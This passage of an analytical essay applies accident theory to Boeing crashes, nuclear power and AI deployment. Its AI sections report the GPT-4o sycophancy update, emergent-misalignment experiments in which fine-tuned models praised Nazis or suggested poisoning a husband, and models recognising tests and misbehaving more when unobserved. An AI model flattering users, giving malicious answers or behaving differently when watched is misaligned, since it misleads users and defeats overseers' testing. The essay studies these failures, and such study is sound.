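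The blogger William Collins defends the redemption argument in a 2015 reply to Downer, later published in *Is Nuclear Power Safe?* (Collins, 2022). He concedes that reactor cores have failed more than once per 10,000 reactor-years, over 100 times the rate claimed for new designs. But he argues that nuclear power is no different from other engineering, where people investigate a failure, improve the design and carry on. Downer had written that the public treats the chance of catastrophic failure in reactors as negligible, as it does for dams and bridges. Collins answers that the United States has recorded 1,645 dam failures since 1848. In 1975 the collapse of the Banqiao dam and others in China killed an estimated 230,000 people, yet the Chinese rebuilt Banqiao and nobody accuses dam engineers of disowning its failure.

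Collins is right about dams, and right that a failed safety assessment is not by itself a reason to give up a technology. But he mainly answers a different question from Downer's, which is whether the calculated rates are accurate. Collins agrees that they were not. He argues that the real risk is worth taking, citing evidence about consequences, such as the absence of direct deaths from the Fukushima meltdowns. Downer says the small calculated probabilities have shut out this kind of discussion. If meltdowns are much more likely than regulators have assumed, regulators need to study what a meltdown would do, plan larger evacuations and reconsider putting several reactors on one site. At Fukushima, radiation from the first explosion made it harder for workers to save the neighbouring reactors.

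Downer's other reply is that aviation became safe by learning from thousands of accidents, many of them in its early decades, when passengers tolerated far more risk than they do now. He doubts that the public would allow the nuclear industry as many.

The pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute's *Wide-Body Aircraft* compares the two industries and concludes that reactors will have to become much smaller, so that manufacturers can learn faster by building large numbers of them. In Downer's terms, a standard factory-built reactor could provide both design stability and service experience. Ten thousand identical reactors would accumulate 300,000 reactor-years in 30 years, enough to test a rate of one in 100,000. For most of those 30 years, however, regulators would still depend on tests and models, and any false belief built into the design would be present in every reactor.

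## Later aviation accidents as tests of the account, 2018 to 2026

Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, extended the argument about jetliners and reactors to other technologies that must almost never fail, such as deep-sea drilling platforms and the systems behind nuclear deterrence. He also renamed epistemic accidents "rational accidents", partly because experts rationally hold the false beliefs behind them and partly because it is rational to expect such accidents.

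Two chapters of the book are about what safety costs and what makes companies pay for it. Downer summarised some of the reasoning in an essay published at about the same time. The habits that made airliners reliable were expensive because manufacturers had to pay for research into accidents and close calls, accept findings that they were at fault, and put off innovations that might have won them sales.

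Regulators can't fully enforce these habits. They can demand closer scrutiny of a new design than of a "light modification", but nobody can define exactly where a light modification ends, and somebody still has to judge which parts are critical to safety. A great deal of money depends on these judgements, so the attitudes of the managers who make them matter too. This makes aviation's success even harder to transfer, because the FAA's rules, which a drilling company could copy, leave out much of the judgement that made airliners safe.

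The addition makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. If a manufacturer had good reasons for its false belief, the accident counts as rational, and if it didn't, the accident counts as a lapse in its culture. But one claim in the essay is specific enough to check. Downer writes that when the manufacturer is responsible for a jetliner's failure, the accident is "almost always" a rational one. Two older cases already count against this claim. McDonnell Douglas had ample warning about the DC-10's cargo door before the crash near Paris, and a Boeing team did the faulty repair that caused the 1985 crash of a Japan Airlines 747. More recent accidents are a better test because investigators have published a great deal about what the manufacturer knew.

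### The 737 MAX: one sensor and four seconds

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both aircraft were less than four months old (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*), so structural ageing did not cause the crashes.

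The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. The 737 sits low on the ground, so Boeing had to mount them further forward, and this sometimes made the nose pitch up, as the University of Michigan's Ford School explains. Boeing's remedy was a piece of software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It worked like this:

1. A sensor on the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
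2. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control columns. Five seconds after they let go, MCAS would start again if the reading was still too high.
4. To stop it for good, they had to cut off electric power to the stabilizer and turn a wheel by hand.

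The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. The pilots countered the software more than 20 times before they lost control.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the stabilizer within about four seconds. In the first version of MCAS, this mattered little because the software could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speeds. The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds now had to undo

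4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

while one who took ten seconds had to undo the full 2.5. Boeing was making the same assumption about pilots as before, but an error in it had become far more dangerous.

The assumption had some basis. FAA guidance allowed it, and pilots already trained for a stabilizer that moves by itself. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, cut off power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely, though with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit.

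But Boeing had tested the assumption badly. In 2019 the NTSB pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabilizer without simulating the faulty sensor reading that would cause this in service. A faulty reading also shakes the pilot's control column and sets off false warnings about speed and altitude, so the pilots in the accidents had to deal with several problems instead of the one Boeing had tested. This is the problem of relevance again, but it was far easier to solve than at Aloha, because Boeing already had the simulator and only needed to add the alarms.

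Boeing also had evidence that four seconds was too short. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, but also Boeing's secrecy and poor oversight by the FAA.

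Boeing had a commercial reason not to draw attention to MCAS. It wanted the MAX to count as an incremental upgrade, which would spare airlines the cost of simulator training and let Boeing avoid detailed FAA scrutiny, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Boeing treated the pilots as the backup for MCAS, but its operations manual did not tell them how the software worked or how little time they would have to respond. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers did not know Boeing had made MCAS more powerful.

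MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) recounts that after the first crash, Boeing pointed to Lion Air's maintenance and pilots. On 6 November 2018, Boeing warned airlines that false sensor data could push the nose down repeatedly, and the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual the next day. In December, the FAA estimated that without a permanent fix, the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later.

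The belief about reaction time was partly an honest mistake, which the regulator shared and which both Boeing and the regulator later had to revise. Relying on one sensor was not an honest mistake, because engineers already knew that sensors fail. Boeing eventually fixed MCAS by making it compare both sensors, act only once each time the angle of attack rose too high, and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. None of these changes required a discovery about how aircraft behave. The first crash was therefore mainly an organisational failure, though a false but widely shared assumption contributed to it. By the second crash, the danger was known, and the main error was trusting that a warning would be enough.

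Understanding Society's *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure* (2019) suggested a corporate and regulatory explanation before the official investigations finished. Downer similarly attributes the crashes to "avoidable design shortcomings", so he does not count them as rational accidents.

The MAX also shows a danger in relying on design stability. If regulators trust a design because it resembles an older one, a manufacturer can profit by making a new feature look minor. This is consistent with Downer's point about light modifications. Keeping an aircraft's name for fifty years is therefore not enough to show that an industry is cautious.

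### The missing bolts

In January 2024 an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out. The sudden loss of pressure ripped headrests from their mountings and tore the shirt off a teenage boy. Nobody died, but the seats beside the hole happened to be empty.

When Downer wrote his essay, early reports suggested that somebody had left out the bolts, and the NTSB later confirmed this. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets, did not record removing the bolts, and closed it without them. In 2025 the NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause.

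Downer finds the missing bolts more worrying than a failure that nobody could explain. Engineers may learn something about the company from a missing bolt, but they learn nothing about bolts. Downer describes the pursuit of reliability as a "march of nines", in which going from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent means dealing with problems ten times as rare. A manufacturer has to fit the bolts reliably before it can start on problems like these.

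Downer reasons that if Boeing was failing at something so cheap and easy to check, it was probably also neglecting measures that are expensive and hard to justify, such as studying tiny risks or turning down a profitable innovation. The effects of that neglect would build up slowly and might not show for decades.

This suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin, and Downer himself warns against drawing large conclusions from small samples. Different people fit bolts and choose designs. Pressure to deliver aircraft quickly could affect both groups, but one missing set of bolts doesn't prove that it did. Boeing also made simple and disastrous mistakes in the period Downer admires, including the 747 repair. To show a decline, he would need to compare how often such errors happened then and now.

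### UPS Flight 2976

On 4 November 2025 a UPS cargo plane lost its left engine as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky, for Honolulu. The plane climbed no more than about 30 feet above the ground and crashed into buildings beyond the runway. The three pilots and 12 people on the ground died, one of them 51 days later.

The aircraft was an MD-11, a three-engined type that McDonnell Douglas developed from the DC-10. Boeing became responsible for the type when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Each wing engine hangs from a pylon. Two lugs at the back of the pylon, thick metal loops one in front of the other, together hold a steel bearing. The bearing is a ball inside a collar called a race, and a bolt through the ball fastens the pylon to the wing.

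The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* described fatigue cracks in both lugs. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, published in January 2026, reported that laboratory staff had since examined the bearing and found its race split in two. Fatigue cracks had started all the way round the race's inner surface, at the edge of a groove, and covered about 75 per cent of the broken surface. The remaining metal had snapped under load.

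Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) explains how a broken race can bring down an aircraft. Damage to the race changes how the two lugs share the load, which can bend or crack them. At Louisville the cracked lugs broke just after the nose lifted, when the tension on them was highest. The engine and pylon swung up and over the fuselage.

Boeing had expected the aircraft to survive such a failure because it believed that if one lug broke, the other would hold. This standard fail-safe design depended on the second lug being sound, but a broken race could damage both lugs, making it a common cause of failure.

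The NTSB found ten earlier failures of these bearings in service. Aviation Week gives details of most of them:

| Date | What mechanics found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Race broken in half, front lug bent | Boeing advised replacing the bearing at once and the lugs' supporting structure later |
| August 2007 | Broken race on a FedEx aircraft | FedEx told the FAA, and Boeing approved a repair, perhaps without knowing what had broken |
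| September 2007 | Broken race and a cracked lug, after 6,058 flights | Boeing's safety review board decided it was "not a safety issue" |
| By early 2009 | Three more bearing problems, one with a bent lug | Boeing revised its advice to airlines in 2011 |
| 2020 to 2022 | Three more failures | Nobody reported the last one to Boeing or the FAA |

In 2007 the board relied on an analysis in which the crack in the lug showed "practically no growth". It also relied on mechanics to inspect the mounting every 30 months.

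Boeing nevertheless redesigned the bearing without the groove. In May 2008 it told airlines about the new part in a service letter, a type of notice manufacturers usually use for routine information. Boeing mentioned one broken bearing in the letter and said that existing inspections were sufficient. In the 2011 version, it mentioned four failures on three aircraft and said that they would not endanger a flight. It did not mention damage to the lugs in either letter. Boeing recommended the new bearing when an old one became unserviceable, but still allowed airlines to fit another of the old kind.

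UPS read both letters and decided that it did not need to act. Boeing had also added a more thorough inspection of the bearing to the maintenance manual, which explains how to do a job. But Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, reported for the Associated Press that Boeing never added the inspection to the federally approved maintenance schedule, which would have made it compulsory, and that UPS never required it.

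UPS did require general and detailed visual inspections every 72 months. Mechanics had last done them in October 2021, four years before the crash, so the aircraft had gone much longer without an inspection than Boeing's review board had assumed. Mechanics had greased the bearings only 17 days before the crash.

A more thorough inspection of the lugs was originally due at 19,900 flights. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to raise the limit to 29,260, using a fatigue-life calculation from the aircraft's certification, and the FAA agreed. The aircraft that crashed had made 21,043 flights. Under the original limit, mechanics would have had to do this inspection at least 1,143 flights before the crash. But the original limit was also doubtful, because Boeing had known since 2007 of a lug that cracked after less than a third as many flights.

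### Whether Boeing had good reason to trust the second lug

At the NTSB's hearing in May 2026, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged that they had misunderstood the danger, which supports Downer's account. The volume of reports also supports it. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year under its safety agreement, and only 50 to 100 lead to compulsory directives. A report of a broken bearing would not have stood out unless somebody connected it with the others.

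Connecting them was difficult because nobody had them all. Airlines reported seven of the ten failures to Boeing and four to the FAA, and only two of these reached both. That left Boeing unaware of three and the FAA unaware of six. There were probably others that nobody reported. If reports to Boeing and to the FAA were independent, a standard method for estimating hidden cases gives a total of about

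7 × 4 ÷ 2 = 14

failures. The numbers are too small to trust this figure, but when UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s after the accident, it found broken races on three more. A system for learning from experience works only if the experience reaches the people who could learn from it.

Still, the reports Boeing had were more alarming than its letters suggested. By early 2009 it knew of two bent lugs and a cracked one. These showed that a failed bearing could damage the structure that was supposed to survive it, though they did not prove that both lugs could break together. Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that news of the cracked lug had not reached the formal review process, and that the decision "might very well have been different" if it had.

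Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator for the FAA and the NTSB, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas had already issued a bulletin in 1980 calling failure of the bearing race a "safety of flight condition". A year earlier, an American Airlines DC-10 had lost its left engine and pylon on take-off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. Investigators traced that crash to damage that maintenance workers had caused while refitting the engine with a forklift. According to Guzzetti, the airline had removed the engine to inspect this same bearing. He was surprised that Boeing judged the danger less serious in 2011.

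The earlier judgement was at least relevant, although a defender of Boeing could object that the 1980 bulletin concerned a different aircraft. After the Louisville crash, the FAA grounded the DC-10 as well as the MD-11 because their designs were similar.

At Louisville, the false belief was fairly reasonable for UPS to hold but much less so for Boeing. UPS's engineers relied on Boeing's assessment, and the letters left out the evidence that might have made them doubt it. They had some evidence of their own, because one of the early failures had happened on a UPS aircraft. Downer's definition requires good reasons for holding an assumption but doesn't specify who must have had them.

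### Louisville and Aloha

Boeing was responsible for both designs, and the two accidents have a good deal in common:

| | Aloha, 1988 | UPS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Cracked skin will open safely in a flap | If one lug breaks, the other will hold |
| Why the protection failed | Cracks had weakened the metal beyond the tear straps, or the straps had come loose | Both lugs had fatigue cracks |
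| Safer design already available | A new lap joint, from 1972 | A bearing without the groove, from 2008 |
| Inspection that airlines did not have to do | The S-10 joint, in Boeing's bulletin | The bearing, in Boeing's maintenance manual |
| What Boeing told airlines | Look for fatigue cracks in all the lap joints | The bearing failure does not endanger the flight |

In each case Boeing improved a weak part but left the old version in service, relying on a second safeguard that the same damage could defeat. Replacing every old bearing with the new one would probably have prevented the UPS accident, even if everyone had still believed that one lug was enough. Like Aloha, the UPS accident involved a false engineering belief but was probably avoidable.

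The evidence against the belief was stronger before the Louisville accident than before the Aloha accident. Boeing had reports of damaged lugs, and the known support for its confidence was an analysis on paper. Before the Aloha accident, it had tested an old 737 fuselage, which opened safely. Boeing also warned Aloha more clearly than it warned UPS.

The remedy for the MD-11 depends much less on predicting how the lugs will behave. The FAA let the plane fly again in May 2026 on condition that airlines fit new bearings and inspect them more often. Airlines must now replace the bearings every 4,000 flights, well before the 6,058 flights at which mechanics found the cracked lug in 2007. FedEx has resumed flying its MD-11s, but UPS has retired all of its own.

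The official cause was still undetermined in July 2026, when Funk reported that the NTSB might not publish its final report until late that year or early 2027. Guzzetti thought that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the company that maintained the aircraft had all contributed. The NTSB was also studying why the aircraft failed to climb with two engines still attached. UPS said at the hearing that it could have inspected the bearings every day without detecting a failure, but the NTSB's chair dismissed the question as speculative, according to the local station Z93 Country (2026). The three broken races that UPS found afterwards suggest that at least some failures were detectable. Nobody has established when the race on the accident aircraft broke, or how long the lugs took to crack after that.

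Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 failure, the first in the series. One of its directors testified that he could not explain how his predecessors had decided which early cases needed a formal safety review. Without those records, it may be impossible to tell whether they had good reasons to trust the second lug or simply assumed it would hold.

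## AI systems deployed before their behaviour is understood, 2018 to 2026

Boeing's engineers knew how much load each of the MD-11's lugs had to carry, though they misjudged what a broken bearing could do to the lugs. Developers of modern AI systems seldom know this much about a system's parts, because they train the system on examples instead of designing it piece by piece. They then release it while still learning how it behaves.

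### Accident theory comes to AI

Most of the researchers who first applied accident theory to AI started from Perrow. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argued in 2018 that AI systems are prone to normal accidents. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that operators find the whole system harder to understand as AI components become more complex and take on more jobs. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence accidents waiting to happen?*, add that algorithms will increasingly act on one another directly, which tightens the coupling. They conclude that a normal accident involving AI is "only a matter of time".

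The complexity is hard to dispute, but the coupling depends on how people use the system. Somebody who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ignore it or ask a colleague, so there is plenty of slack. Two trading programs that respond to each other within milliseconds leave almost no slack. Critics of Perrow's theory objected that no accident-free period could refute it, and the same is true of this prediction.

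Other researchers have concentrated on organisations. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on Leveson's work to warn that investigators who trace an accident back through a chain of events tend to find technical faults and operator errors but miss wider causes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that many approaches to AI safety confuse making a system safer with making it work better. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers with the organisations behind Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and warns that a company can comply fully with its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe.

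In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board carried out a full investigation and found that the operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. The software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before hitting her but kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

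Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, used this crash to sort the sources of risk into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The epistemic group is similar to Downer's category, but the crash was not an epistemic accident, because nobody has good reason to believe that pedestrians keep to crosswalks. Published work that applies Downer's category to AI by name is hard to find, and neither Downer nor these researchers made the comparisons that follow.

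### Why training produces behaviour that nobody specified

A neural network turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, these calculations depend on billions of numbers called parameters. Developers choose examples and a measure of error, and a program adjusts the parameters little by little to reduce the error, so nobody chooses the parameters individually.

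Many different settings can fit the same examples. Suppose the only examples are that an input of 0 should give 0 and an input of 1 should give 1. The rules y = x and y = x² both fit, but for an input of 10 the first gives 10 and the second gives 100. The developers of a language model have vastly more examples, but vastly more rules would also fit them. The developers can read every parameter, but they have no formula, like the one for stress in a fuselage, for predicting what the model will do with a new input.

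OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chatbot, ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and train it further on a smaller set of ideal responses, a step called fine-tuning. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Each is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, and the weight they give each one affects how the model behaves.

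Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that conventional safety engineering requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning.

The less developers understand their systems, the fewer of their accidents can fit Downer's category of epistemic accidents. An accident fits only if the developer had a specific, well-supported expectation that proved false, for example that a model with good test results would behave well in use. A developer who admits to not knowing how a model will behave has no such expectation, so any harm the model does results from a risk the developer knowingly took.

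### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI's staff had recognised the problem, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

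Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that this one felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and OpenAI's published guidelines discourage it, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

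The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also used such ratings to judge its trials. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. That preference could push the model towards flattery during training and then make the flattery look like an improvement in the trial. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because the trial shared a weakness with the update it was checking. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post, reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

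OpenAI falsely believed that an update that did well in these tests and with these users was fit to release. It had some grounds for this belief, but they didn't cover the danger its own staff had been discussing. It could have avoided the mistake without new knowledge, by writing a test for sycophancy or by holding the update back while somebody looked into the testers' unease. Although the testers were worried about the model's tone and did not identify sycophancy as the problem, this was still mainly a failure of foresight.

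Perrow's theory also fits part of this case. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial-looking on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. No component had failed, and nobody had predicted how the changes would interact.

Afterwards OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the metrics were good, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to announce even subtle updates. It concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The same could be said of design changes such as the stiffer skin on the Boeing 707's tail.

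### Emergent misalignment

A better example of a reasonable expectation that proved false comes from an experiment rather than an accident. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit organisation, found the result by chance.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which requests for code were answered with insecure code that was not labelled as insecure. To find out whether the model could describe what it had learned, they asked it to rate the security of its code out of 100, and it answered 15. They then asked it to rate its alignment with human values, and it answered 40. These low scores led them to test it further. The model refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but it sometimes answered harmless questions by praising the Nazis or saying that AI should enslave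 humans. When a user said she was tired of her husband, it suggested giving him muffins laced with antifreeze.

The fine-tuned models gave clearly misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without this training almost never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it less often, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code. Fine-tuning on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, also produced it.

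It was wrong to expect that teaching a model one narrow task would mostly change how it did that task. Nobody was harmed, so there was no accident. But companies routinely fine-tune models for special purposes, and this expectation makes the practice seem safe.

Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and found one feature that corresponded to a toxic character, or persona. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the malice. They suggest that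 a model learns to represent many kinds of character from the text it is first trained on, and that later training on bad answers makes the villainous ones more active. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average fine-tuning prompt in the original model's internal representation. The distance is

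1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two sets of internal activity, treated as vectors. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew the worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues saw no such pattern when they simply instructed a model to play an evil character. They also rewrote training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing the content, and the effect fell by about half.

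The correlation is somewhat inflated because they report the layer of each network where it was strongest, though they found the same pattern in many other layers. The two explanations may also be compatible, since fine-tuning could bring out a villainous persona mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. Wang and colleagues have the better evidence that persona features can cause misalignment, because they changed the features and the behaviour changed. However, Li and colleagues show that no single internal direction accounts for misalignment in every model.

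Li and colleagues call the effect predictable, but they worked out what to measure only after others had discovered it. Before 2025 nobody had an obvious reason to calculate these distances, so failing to predict the effect could still have been a reasonable mistake. Similarly, Boeing could have predicted how a row of cracked rivet holes would behave if it had known to test one.

The remedy may also depend on a mistaken belief. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery in a different model, after about 40 examples of sound financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They studied only one model,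 so this doesn't refute the OpenAI result, but a company that relies on a repair with so few examples should check whether differences in answer length explain its apparent success.

### When a model can recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, because its output depends on its input, and test inputs often differ from ordinary ones. The scenario may be oddly tidy, for example, or may offer a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave. This makes the problem of relevance worse than it is for an aluminium panel, which cracks in the same way whether or not anybody is testing it.

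Volkswagen built diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. American regulators announced in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to do this, but training could produce a similar difference between a language model's behaviour in tests and in use without anyone intending it, if most of the situations in which the model learned to behave well resembled tests.

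Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 ordinary conversations but never in a conversation it recognises as a test, and that it recognises 90 per cent of tests. In 10,000 test conversations, developers should expect to see

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 1

case of misbehaviour, when the true rate would give 10. If they run ten times as many tests, they will see about 10 cases instead of 100, and their estimate will still be ten times too low. More testing reduces random error but does nothing about this one.

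In September 2025 Anthropic reported, in the safety document for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Such experiments let developers estimate how much the recognition biases test results, provided they have found the right features. A model may also recognise a test without remarking on it. Developers can reduce the cues that reveal a test by building tests from records of real conversations. They can also monitor the model in service, but they will then learn about some faults only after those faults have reached the public.

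### More experience than aviation, but less stability

Aviation made up for the limits of testing by accumulating service experience with designs that changed very little. AI developers can accumulate experience much faster. If people hold 500 million conversations a day with a chatbot, a fault that appears once in ten million conversations will appear about 50 times on the first day. Even a large fleet of airliners would take years to expose a fault that rare.

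Engineers can learn from a fault only if somebody notices it. An airliner crash is obvious, but a person whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision may be pleased with that decision. The model may also have changed by the time anyone understands what went wrong. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, while Boeing took fifty years to produce four generations of the 737.

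Some of the learning still carries over from one model to the next. A test for sycophancy works on any chatbot, whatever its internal design, though one model may fail a test that the previous one passed. Developers can at least correct a mistake quickly. OpenAI withdrew its update in about a day, while the FAA was still ordering airlines to replace lap joints on old 737s 14 years after the Aloha accident.

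### What Waymo's mileage can show

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its record is easier to judge than a chatbot's because crashes are easy to count. Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. To be 95 per cent confident that a driverless car has a lower rate than this, an analyst who sees no deaths at all needs a distance of m miles, where

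e^(−0.000000012 × m) = 0.05

m ≈ 250 million miles

Waymo's cars have driven further than that, and they have been involved in fatal crashes. In early 2025, NBC Bay Area reported the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, in which a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. That September, a motorcyclist died in Tempe. According to the federal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the Waymo was slowing to turn and yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reports that another car then struck the rider and drove away.

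The conclusion depends on whether these deaths count:

| Deaths counted in 270 million miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles (95 per cent confidence) | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 250 million |
| One | 1.8 | 395 million |
| Two | 2.3 | 525 million |

Waymo's cars have had two known deaths, where the average car would have had about three. That difference is too small to rule out that Waymo's cars are as dangerous as the average car.

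The national figure includes people who died through somebody else's mistake, so leaving both deaths out of Waymo's record alone because other drivers seem to have been at fault would be unfair to human drivers. Counting every death in a crash that involved a Waymo would be unfair to Waymo, because a death in a two-car collision appears once in the national total but would appear in the records of both cars. The national rate is also a poor standard for a taxi that works in cities, and Waymo advises against using it.

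Injuries are more common than deaths, so they give much clearer evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are. By March 2026, after 220.6 million miles, the cars had been in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 50 expected for human drivers on comparable streets. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the American insurers' research body IIHS, found 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile. Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. They make it likely that Waymo's cars also kill fewer people, unless a rare fault causes deaths without first causing many injuries.

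All of these figures describe the past, and the software keeps changing. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. If it replaced its software with something importantly different every three months, no version would drive much further than that. A car exactly as dangerous as the average would be likely to get through those 50 million miles without a death:

e^(−1.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55

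A single version would need 15 months to reach 250 million miles at that pace. Miles driven by earlier versions still provide some evidence if each update is small, but somebody has to judge whether an update is small, and aircraft manufacturers have sometimes judged this badly.

The roads Waymo's cars drive on also change. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow, so it provides very little evidence about driving in either condition. Waymo (2026) described expanding to airports and a larger part of the Bay Area. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports a review of 78 serious crashes, many of which involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. Stopping unnecessarily on a slow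 city street is usually a nuisance, but on a freeway it can kill someone. The belief that such a habit is harmless could therefore be well supported by 200 million miles of city driving and still prove false in the next stage of expansion.

### Predictions, staged release and guards

Many AI failures can be explained without a theory of unavoidable accidents, because people had predicted them. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy, and Uber could easily have foreseen that pedestrians would cross roads away from marked crossings. Developers can't tell from a general prediction which update will go wrong, but they can still test for the problem. Emergent misalignment is harder to explain as a failure that people had predicted.

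Developers can also release a system in stages. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 300,000 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once, and far fewer people will encounter it than in a full release. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o shows the limit of this method, because users could presumably see the sycophancy and they liked it.

Assurance, the work of building a justified case that a system is safe, can get further than testing alone because engineers begin with some confidence in the design. Let p be the probability that a system has no serious fault, and q the chance that a faulty system fails on any one trip. The chance of n trips without a failure is

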